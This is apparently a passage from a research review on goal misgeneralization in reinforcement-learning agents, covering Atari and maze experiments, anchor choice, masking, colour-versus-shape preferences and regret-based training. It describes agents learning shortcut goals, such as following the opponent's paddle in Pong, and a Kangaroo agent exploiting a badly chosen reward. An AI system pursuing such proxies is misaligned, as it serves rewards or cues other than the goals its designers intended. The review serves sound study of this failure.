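| Transformer, relative | about 1% | about 0% | 4% |
| Simple network, absolute | 44% | 85–93% | 62% |
| Simple network, relative | 5% | 85–93% | 7% |
| Convolutional network, pixels | 88% | – | 7% |

Shifts left the relative agents' inputs identical to the originals, so their small losses must be due to chance. The pixel agent lost the most, although it was the only one with convolutional layers. In Breakout its average score fell from 205 to 9. The equivariance of those layers probably did not protect it because the usual network for Atari flattens its final feature maps.

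The transformer has no positional encoding and averages its output tokens, so shuffling the list of objects cannot affect its output. The simple network has separate weights for each place in the list, so shuffling can change its output even when the coordinates are relative. Here, invariance to shifts comes from the coordinates and invariance to order comes from the network, so an agent can have either without the other.

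The modified games test more than symmetry. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the simple network with absolute coordinates scored 31 in the normal game and 0 with the cars stopped, while with relative coordinates it scored 32 in both versions. But in Ms. Pac-Man, a new maze reduced the relative transformer's average score from 2,449 to 214 and the pixel agent's from 3,907 to 466. The relative positions of ghosts and pills do not show where the walls are, so the object-centric agents had probably learned routes that suited the original maze.

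### Four anchors in a game of tag

The choice of anchor mattered more than the invariance itself. Derstroff and colleagues built a small game called Tag to study this. The player controls its speed and steering in a square arena 10 units wide, and has to come within one unit of a target that tends to flee. Five distractors move like the target and differ from it only in type. Two landmarks stand still. After each catch, the target and distractors reappear at random places more than three units away.

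The agents trained for three million steps with the player, the target, a landmark or a distractor as the anchor, with five runs for each anchor. The table shows how many catches they made in 500 steps.

| Anchor | Transformer | Simple network |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| None (absolute coordinates) | 1.8 | 5.6 |

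All four anchors provide the same invariance. If the entire arena moved, including the landmarks, none of the lists would change. Yet using the landmark as the anchor worked no better than using absolute coordinates. Derstroff and colleagues explain that positions relative to a fixed landmark differ from absolute positions only by a constant. The arena never moved during training or testing, so the agents had no use for this invariance.

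The landmark list did not lack information either. Subtracting one object's relative position from another's removes the anchor:

(p_i − p_a) − (p_j − p_a) = p_i − p_j

A network could therefore compute the target's position relative to the player from any of the lists, but how much computation this takes depends on the anchor. Two scenes illustrate the difference. The landmark in this example is at (2.5, 2.5), and its heading is along the horizontal axis.

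| | Scene 1 | Scene 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player, absolute | (2, 3), facing up | (8, 5), facing left |
| Target, absolute | (2, 7) | (4, 5) |
| Target, from the player | 4 ahead, 0 to the side | 4 ahead, 0 to the side |
| Player, from the landmark | (−0.5, 0.5), facing up | (5.5, 2.5), facing left |
| Target, from the landmark | (−0.5, 4.5) | (1.5, 2.5) |

In both scenes, the best move is roughly to speed up and go straight ahead. The network can work this out from the target's entry alone when the player is the anchor, but when the landmark is the anchor, it has to subtract the player's position from the target's and then rotate the result by the player's heading.

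The useful symmetry in Tag therefore differs from the one in the proof. It moves the player and the target together and leaves the landmarks, distractors and walls in place. If the player is the anchor, this change alters every entry except the target's. If the landmark is the anchor, it alters the player's and target's entries but not the landmarks'. The architecture doesn't force a network anchored on the player to be invariant to this change, but the network can become invariant just by ignoring every entry except the target's.

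The trained transformers seem to have pursued the target without relying on any fixed place. When Derstroff and colleagues changed the number of distractors from five to zero, one or ten, the agents still made between 21.9 and 22.5 catches. They made 21.9 with both landmarks removed and 22.2 with four landmarks.

The target also works as an anchor for the transformer, because the player's entry then contains the relation between the two. The simple network did only about half as well with the target as with the player, and its results varied widely. Steering is relative to the player's heading, so only the player's frame matches the controls. Labash and colleagues found a similar advantage when an agent's view and its controls used the same frame. A distractor is the worst anchor, perhaps because every position in the list changes when the distractor moves or turns, even if the player's best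 action stays the same.

Tag shows how an anchor can make an object goal easier to learn. The target moved throughout training, so no fixed place or direction would have reliably led to it. Tag therefore doesn't show which goal an agent learns when several would earn the same reward. In the corridor, anchoring on the agent still allows it to learn either "go right" or "go to the coin".

Derstroff and colleagues chose the ball as the anchor in simulated table football, since each side controls eleven figures on four rods and no single figure represents the player. Their relative transformer beat the absolute one by 49,927 goals to 73, and beat a simple network given the positions of the rods and the ball by 49,670 to 330. The effect on skill is large, but here too the ball moved during training.

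### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

An agent can receive a perfect list of objects and still follow the wrong one. In Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The opponent is a program whose paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are therefore more than 99% correlated, and an agent that keeps its paddle level with the opponent's will usually be in position to hit the ball.

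Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered that agents learn this shortcut. They had built agents called SCoBots, whose decisions people can follow step by step:

1. An object detector lists the objects and their properties.
2. Fixed formulas compute relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds.
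3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and an algorithm then converts it into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions.

The first two steps are "concept bottlenecks", because all information has to pass through quantities that people can understand. When Delfosse and colleagues followed the decision tree for Pong, they found that the agent moved its paddle according to the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They suggest that the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable cue because the game draws the ball with a flicker.

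The finding was tested with two modified games. In NoEnemy, the opponent plays but is invisible. In LazyEnemy, the opponent is visible but stops moving after returning the ball. Both the SCoBots and ordinary agents trained on pixels fell to about the level of random play in NoEnemy.

LazyEnemy is the more informative test for learned goals. Hiding the opponent removes an object that was always there in training, so an agent might fail just because the input is unfamiliar. LazyEnemy keeps every object and breaks only the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball. Suppose the opponent returns the ball at height 40, and the ball arrives on the agent's side at height 80. In the normal game the opponent's paddle would be near 80 by then, but the lazy opponent is still at 40. An agent with the intended goal goes to 80, while an agent that follows the paddle stays near 40 and misses. Moving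 the coin in CoinRun is a similar test, where the end wall corresponds to the opponent's paddle.

The pixel agents' importance maps, which show the parts of a picture that most influence a decision, would not have revealed the problem. They highlighted the player, the ball and the opponent, which seemed sensible, but they did not show what the agents used each object for.

The repair is simple when the agent receives a list of objects. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list and trained new agents, which played well both in the normal game and with the opponent hidden, so an agent can win without tracking the opponent. The repair worked only because a person had noticed the shortcut and knew which object to remove.

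Their agents in Kangaroo had a different problem that the object list could not fix. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor to rescue her child, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Agents that stayed to punch monkeys were pursuing what the game rewarded, so the problem was a badly chosen reward rather than goal misgeneralization. With an extra reward for getting closer to the child, the agents completed the level.

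### Masks and the Pong shortcut

A designer can also give a convolutional network information about objects without replacing the picture by a list. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, did this by blanking out everything except the detected objects. Their method, OCCAM, needs only a box around each object, and they tried four versions:

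- Object masks keep the pixels inside each box.
- Binary masks fill every box with white.
- Class masks fill each box with a shade that depends on the object's type.
- Planes use a separate black-and-white picture for each type.

They compared these with ordinary pixels and with a list of objects in absolute coordinates. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and every agent scored 21 in the normal game.

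| Input | Opponent stops after returning the ball | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | −4.4 | not tested |
| Object masks | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Binary masks | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Class masks | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| Planes | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| List of objects | −21.0 | −20.9 |

The agents that received the list lost nearly every point, even though it contained the ball's exact position. Blüml and colleagues attribute the difference to locality. A convolutional filter relates things that are close together, and the ball is close to the agent's paddle when the agent has to hit it, while the opponent's paddle is always on the other side of the screen. In the list, neither the ball's entry nor the opponent's is closer to the player's.

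Results with masking still varied considerably between training runs. With three runs per version, the 95% intervals for binary masks and planes against the lazy opponent ran from about −2 to 20.

Relative coordinates may help for a similar reason. When Derstroff and colleagues hid the opponent, the transformer using absolute coordinates fell from 18 to −20, and the simple network using them fell from 18 to −19. Both agents using relative coordinates kept their scores. When positions are relative to the player's paddle, the ball's offset shrinks to almost nothing as the two meet, which could make the ball stand out from the opponent. But SCoBots also received distances between objects and still learned the shortcut, so relative positions do not reliably prevent it.

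The results for pixel agents also conflict. Delfosse and colleagues' agents failed when the opponent was hidden, but Derstroff and colleagues' pixel agent scored 17 whether the opponent was visible or hidden. Both groups used PPO and a convolutional network, though Derstroff and colleagues trained for twice as many frames. The kind of input therefore doesn't fully determine whether an agent learns to follow the wrong paddle.

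A detector that leaves out an important part of the background can also make an agent rely on a memorized route instead of the scene. In River Raid, the player flies a plane along a winding river, which the object masks hide. In the normal game, pixel agents and agents with object masks both scored about 7,900. When Blüml and colleagues straightened the river, the pixel agents still scored about 6,700, but those with masks fell to 2,900. The agents with masks must have learned the river's usual course from experience, since they could not see it.

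### Easier games, lower scores

HackAtari, the source of the modified Pong games, changes Atari games by rewriting values in the console's memory while a game runs. Some changes affect only colours. Others move objects or alter how they behave, and most are meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. An agent that has learned the intended task should therefore do about as well as before, without further training.

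The benchmark's developers recruited more than a hundred players online to check that the changes do not make the games harder for people. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and then a modified version for 15 minutes each. The table compares their scores with those of agents trained on pixels with DQN, PPO and IMPALA, the method the Impala-CNN is named after.

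| Change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Frostbite, ice floes in easier positions | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo, dangers removed | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Bank Heist, two police cars | 269 → 242 | 1,064 → 0 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |

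People generally improved or stayed at about the same level. They always played the original first, so practice may explain part of their improvement, but it could not explain why the agents' performance collapsed. The IMPALA agents handled the stopped cars and the lazy opponent but failed at the other three changes. The comparison cannot show whether they succeeded at those two because of IMPALA's network or its training method.

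A lower score does not always mean that an agent has learned the wrong goal. A chicken that stands still beside a road of parked cars may have learned to wait for a certain pattern of traffic, which is closer to a habit that no longer works. The lazy opponent is a clearer case of a wrong goal because the decision tree showed which object the agent was following.

The developers also compared PPO agents that received different inputs.

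| Game | Pixels | Object masks | Planes | List of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 99 | 94 | 97 | 87 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | −1 | 80 | 96 | 87 |
| Boxing, boxers' positions switched | 57 | −53 | 37 | −35 |
| Freeway | 31 | 33 | 33 | 31 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 25 | 23 | 33 | 31 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 8 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Fishing Derby | 41 | 20 | 47 | 18 |
| Fishing Derby, fish on different sides | −98 | 23 | 30 | 3 |

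Object inputs helped most against changes in appearance. Recolouring the boxer made the pixel agent useless but hardly affected the agents given planes or lists, whose inputs don't show the boxer's colour. Results were mixed when objects behaved differently or started somewhere else. Switching the boxers' positions hurt two of the three object-centric agents far more than the pixel agent, and nearly all the agents failed when the cars were stopped.

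The change in Fishing Derby is the closest of these to moving the coin, because it affects the fish that the player has to catch. The pixel agent's score fell almost to the lowest possible, while the agent with object masks did slightly better than before. This result favors object inputs, but a change in position in Boxing had nearly the opposite effect. An agent given object positions can evidently still rely on where the objects usually are.

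### When detection is imperfect

In most of these experiments, the object detector made almost no mistakes. The Atari agents received object positions that a program called OCAtari reads directly from the game's memory. A robot, or an agent playing an unfamiliar game, would have to find the objects in images and would miss some of them.

Delfosse and colleagues tested milder conditions. During training, they hid each object 5% of the time and added random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. Object-centric neural networks learned comparable policies in all nine games except Kangaroo. They note that replacing the memory reader with a learned detector only after training lowers performance.

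Errors in detecting the anchor would probably do more damage. If the anchor's position is wrong by 3 pixels, every relative position is wrong by the same amount. If the anchor and another object each have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2. If the anchor isn't detected, there is no point to measure from, and Derstroff and colleagues state that their method requires the anchor to be present and locatable at every step. They also chose each anchor by hand. In Tag, a poor choice removed nearly all of the benefit, so a designer who doesn't know which object matters may gain little from relative coordinates.

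Giving an agent both pixels and detected objects makes it less dependent on the detector. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026), in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, added planes of detected objects to the ordinary picture. In Atari games, the resulting agents were more robust to changes and needed less training than agents given only pixels. The picture still shows rivers, mazes and anything else the detector leaves out, but it also keeps the colours and backgrounds that object inputs were meant to remove. Because the planes are aligned with the screen, an agent can still learn a place goal from them.

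## Same architecture, different goals: seeds, features and training levels

Several studies kept the network fixed and changed the random seed, the target's appearance or the training levels. Any differences they found between learned goals cannot come from the architecture, so these studies limit how much architecture alone can explain.

### A yellow line, a yellow gem and a red line

In one of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments, the training target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so no fixed spot or direction led to it. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach it. It seemed to have learned to seek yellow things rather than lines.

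In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a flaw in this test. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the gem only about 20% of the time but the line about half the time, so the agent often couldn't see the line to choose it. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the line.

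They therefore built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 cells with pure colours, clearly visible objects and no dead ends. Training took 40 minutes per agent instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. In each experiment, the agents differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the training levels. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for a random agent. Agents heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of levels counts as a full preference.

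Most of the first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, so the same network and training procedure had produced different learned goals.

### Detection through one colour channel

The explanation lies in how the network receives colours. A picture consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. On a black background, the objects look like this:

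| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training target) | line | line |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem |
| Red line | line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line |

An agent that detects the target through the green channel can't detect the red line, so it goes to the gem. When the same agent has to choose between a green line and the gem, it tends to choose the line, which looks just like its training target in the green channel. The agent seems to choose by colour in the first test and by shape in the second, although it uses the same detector in both.

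The game's usual textures are not equally strong in all three channels, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this by training another 100 agents on black backgrounds. Results for red and green lines became much more alike. When agents chose between a red line and a green one, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. One preference accounted for only 56% of the variance in the other, so something else matters too.

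If one agent uses red and another green, the difference must come from chance or from the colours of the rest of the scene. The architecture favours neither colour, because networks like these normally draw their initial weights from the same distribution for every colour channel.

One result remains unexplained. Agents trained to reach a red line on a black background had only one color channel to use, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no ambiguity. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to each. Some may have avoided the yellow line because of its green component. In other tests, agents from this group seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they treated them as walls.

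They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and gave each eleven tests. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than random play when both objects were lines of a single pure colour. If one training run in 512 produces a particular goal, an experimenter who trains ten agents has about a 2% chance of seeing it.

### When shape matters more

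Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, reached a different conclusion about colour and shape. Their agents used the Nature-CNN with its usual flattening step and trained with PPO in 8-by-8 mazes. The targets were crosses, plusses, diamonds and rings in red, blue or black, placed at random. Of the 298 agents, 12 trained on a single target, 96 trained on one target and then another, and the rest trained with a distractor, an object that earns no reward.

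Each agent then faced all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some in a new colour or shape, with 100 episodes per pair. Brown and Young tested whether the choices were coherent by giving each object a score, as in chess ratings. The probability of choosing object A over object B should then depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A)))

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. With near-ties excluded, the scores predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of pairs. This consistency is notable because training never required the agents to rank objects.

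Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did. The agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, but the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Of all the features, crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although they no longer earned reward. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new target's other feature. For example, an agent trained on another red object before the red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Two agents with the same architecture and current task can therefore have different goals because their earlier tasks differed.

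### The latent policy gradient model

Brown and Young built a mathematical model, called latent policy gradients, that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, w.

An object is a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a one for "red" and a one for "cross". The object's value is

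v = φ · Sw

where S is a ten-by-ten matrix that all agents share. It determines how quickly the simulated agent learns to value each feature, and how much learning about one feature affects another. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

p = exp(v) / (1 + exp(v))

With two objects, the probabilities of reaching A, reaching B and reaching neither are proportional to exp(v_A), exp(v_B) and 1.

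The model simulates each training stage by changing w step by step to increase

J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first term rewards reaching the target. The second is largest when p is one half, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. Without a distractor, the slope of J is

∇J = (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

Each step therefore moves w in the direction Sᵀφ, and learning stops when the target's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a final value of 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the target. A second stage starts from the final w of the first.

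Write M for the matrix SSᵀ. If all values start at zero and training on φ runs until learning stops, another object φ′ ends up with the value

v′ = (1/τ) (φ′ · Mφ) / (φ · Mφ)

M thus measures how similar two objects are for the purpose of learning. Its fitted entry is 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Using the full matrix gives these values:

| Training target | Same shape, but blue | Red plus |
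|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Red diamond | 0.60 | 1.04 |

The formula reproduces the observed difference, with shape winning after the red cross and colour after the red diamond.

It also shows why a shared feature slows new learning. After training on a red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.60 because it is red. The second stage only has to add 0.83 instead of 1.43, so the agent learns less about crosses. A blue cross ends up at 0.28, compared with 0.90 for an agent trained only on the red cross. Psychologists call a similar effect blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light.

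Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers to all 298 agents: the 55 entries of S that can differ from zero, τ, and a starting value for w. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices, so lower is better.

| Prediction | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.177 |
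| Using only the last stage | 0.204 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Feature values fitted to each agent separately | 0.125 |

The last row shows the best possible result for a model that only adds the values of colour and shape. The full model comes close to it without using data on the individual agent's behaviour. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, it also predicted the behaviour of agents with two, with a divergence of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for predicting equal chances. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, but in only 79.0% after Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Ignoring the order of the stages made little difference, so the model may not fully capture the order effects they observed.

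They interpret M as similarity determined by the architecture. But M also depends on the pictures, as the low figure for black suggests. Fitting M for a different network in the same mazes would help separate the two influences, but they used only one network.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compared different features. Ramanauskas and Şimşek compared one pair of shapes, a line and a gem. Brown and Young's general result is an average over four shapes, and even their agents followed colour when diamonds were the target.

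The background probably matters too. On a black background, a red line and a green line share no colour channel, so an object's colour determines whether a given filter can detect it. The floor in Brown and Young's mazes cannot be black, since the walls and some targets are. If it is white, a red cross and a blue cross both appear as dark crosses in the green channel, and a filter that detects one there also detects the other. Shape would then carry over between colours more easily.

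Low resolution may explain some of the original preference for the gem, but not the difference between the later studies, because both used clearly visible objects. The later studies also used different networks, with Ramanauskas and Şimşek using the Impala-CNN. Neither study used the other's network, so it is unknown how much that contributed. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so their averages over many agents are more reliable than their individual examples.

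### Moving the target in some training levels

In these colour experiments the target moved around during training, which ruled out goals based on place or direction. Moving the coin also helps in CoinRun, where agents had run past it. When Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often in the test levels, and randomising more levels helped more.

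Shah and colleagues reproduced both the CoinRun failure and its remedy using a different training algorithm and a different convolutional network, which had a memory, and averaged the results over ten seeds. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level earned almost the same reward in test levels whether the coin was visible or not. When the coin's position in training was instead spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, agents learned to reach coins anywhere.

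The agent-centred view may explain why such a small region was enough. A coin at 85% of the level's length, with the end wall out of sight, looks much like a coin in the middle, so what the agent learns near the end can carry over to the rest of the level.

Agents in the corner maze, which has a fixed view, needed much more variation before they stopped relying on the cheese's usual location. Langosco and colleagues tried regions of size 1 to 16 around the corner, and results in fully random mazes improved as the region grew. This fits the idea that a fixed view and a flattening layer make it harder for agents to apply what they learn in one part of the screen to others, though the two games also differ in other ways.

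### Training on the levels with the most regret

A designer may not know which levels would expose a wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way to search for them, based on regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible return in a level:

regret(π, level) = best return in the level − return of π in the level

An agent that ignores the coin loses little reward on average if the coin is out of place in few levels, but its regret in those levels is high. Minimax regret training searches for the policy with the lowest maximum regret over all possible mixtures of levels.

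Their two theorems compare this objective with ordinary training on a fixed mixture. Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, and β their share after training. In each such level, some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal loses more than C. Under the first theorem, if training stops within ε of the best average return and α is at most ε, it can produce a policy that is optimal for the wrong goal and falls short by more than βC afterwards.

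The second theorem is that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum falls at most ε short of the best return on any mixture of levels. This holds because an agent that sees the whole level could act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε in every level, including those that were rare in training.

An appendix extends the result to any restricted set of policies, such as those a given architecture can represent. If an agent can't see the whole level, or its network can't represent the right policy, zero regret may be impossible and the guarantee weakens. In the corridor, a network whose attention depends only on distance can't represent the goal "go to the coin", whatever levels it trains on.

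### Regret in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small worlds with a fixed view. All agents used PPO and a network based on the Impala-CNN. The baseline was domain randomization, which draws levels from a fixed mixture throughout training. The last column shows roughly what share of distinguishing levels domain randomization needed to produce the right goal.

| World | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Share needed |
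|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | 10% |

The regret-based methods store levels in which the agent's estimated regret is high and train on those more often. One method, prioritized level replay, can store only levels that the fixed mixture produces. The other, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored levels. In the corner world, every regret-based method learned the right goal with 1% distinguishing levels, and some did so with fewer. With exact regret values, ACCEL was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%.

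Calculating regret exactly requires a program that solves each level, which is rarely available. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's recent average return from the best return it has achieved in that level. In the keys-and-chests environment, agents seldom achieved a high return by chance when chests were scarce, so the estimate was misleading, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomization.

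In the dish world, domain randomization was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps of training than most regret-based methods were after 200 million. Choosing levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret failed. In the corner world, about 80% of the levels stored this way were impossible to solve, compared with about 18% of the usual corner levels, and the agents learned little from the stored levels.

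The dish world also shows how the input can favour one goal. The network received the cheese's position in one channel and the dish's position in six identical channels. With only one dish channel, domain randomization was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare, but extra channels made agents much more likely to seek the dish. Identical channels receive the same training signal, so six together can strengthen a response to the dish faster than one can strengthen a response to the cheese.

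### When the levels cannot separate the goals

When levels vary, an agent that pursues the wrong goal earns less reward, so the designer doesn't have to know which invariance the task has. With regret-based training, the designer doesn't even have to know what the wrong goal is. But both approaches require levels in which the goals conflict, and a correct reward in those levels. When the fixed mixture contained no such levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its changes to levels could create them, for example by moving the cheese.

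Sometimes no such levels are available before the agent is deployed. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay constant throughout training and designers can hardly anticipate them all. Their example is an assistant that learned to book restaurant tables before the pandemic and keeps doing so during it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs distinguishing levels, and that without them other methods may be necessary, such as letting the agent ask for help.

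A designer can still build in an invariance in that situation, because the invariance removes goals without help from the reward. In Simple Zelda, for example, rotating the picture helped agents find a key that had always been on the other side in training. However, the designer has to know which property should not matter, and the invariance removes only goals that depend on that property. With the coloured lines, a network that treated all three colour channels alike could not prefer a red line to a green one. It could still tell yellow from red, because yellow fills two channels, so it could still learn to prefer either the yellow gem or the red line.

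Training several agents with different seeds can reveal some of these ambiguities. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that fit the training data and asking a person when they disagree. This would work for the choice between a red and a green line, where Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents split about evenly. It would probably fail in CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues' agents consistently ran past the coin across seeds.
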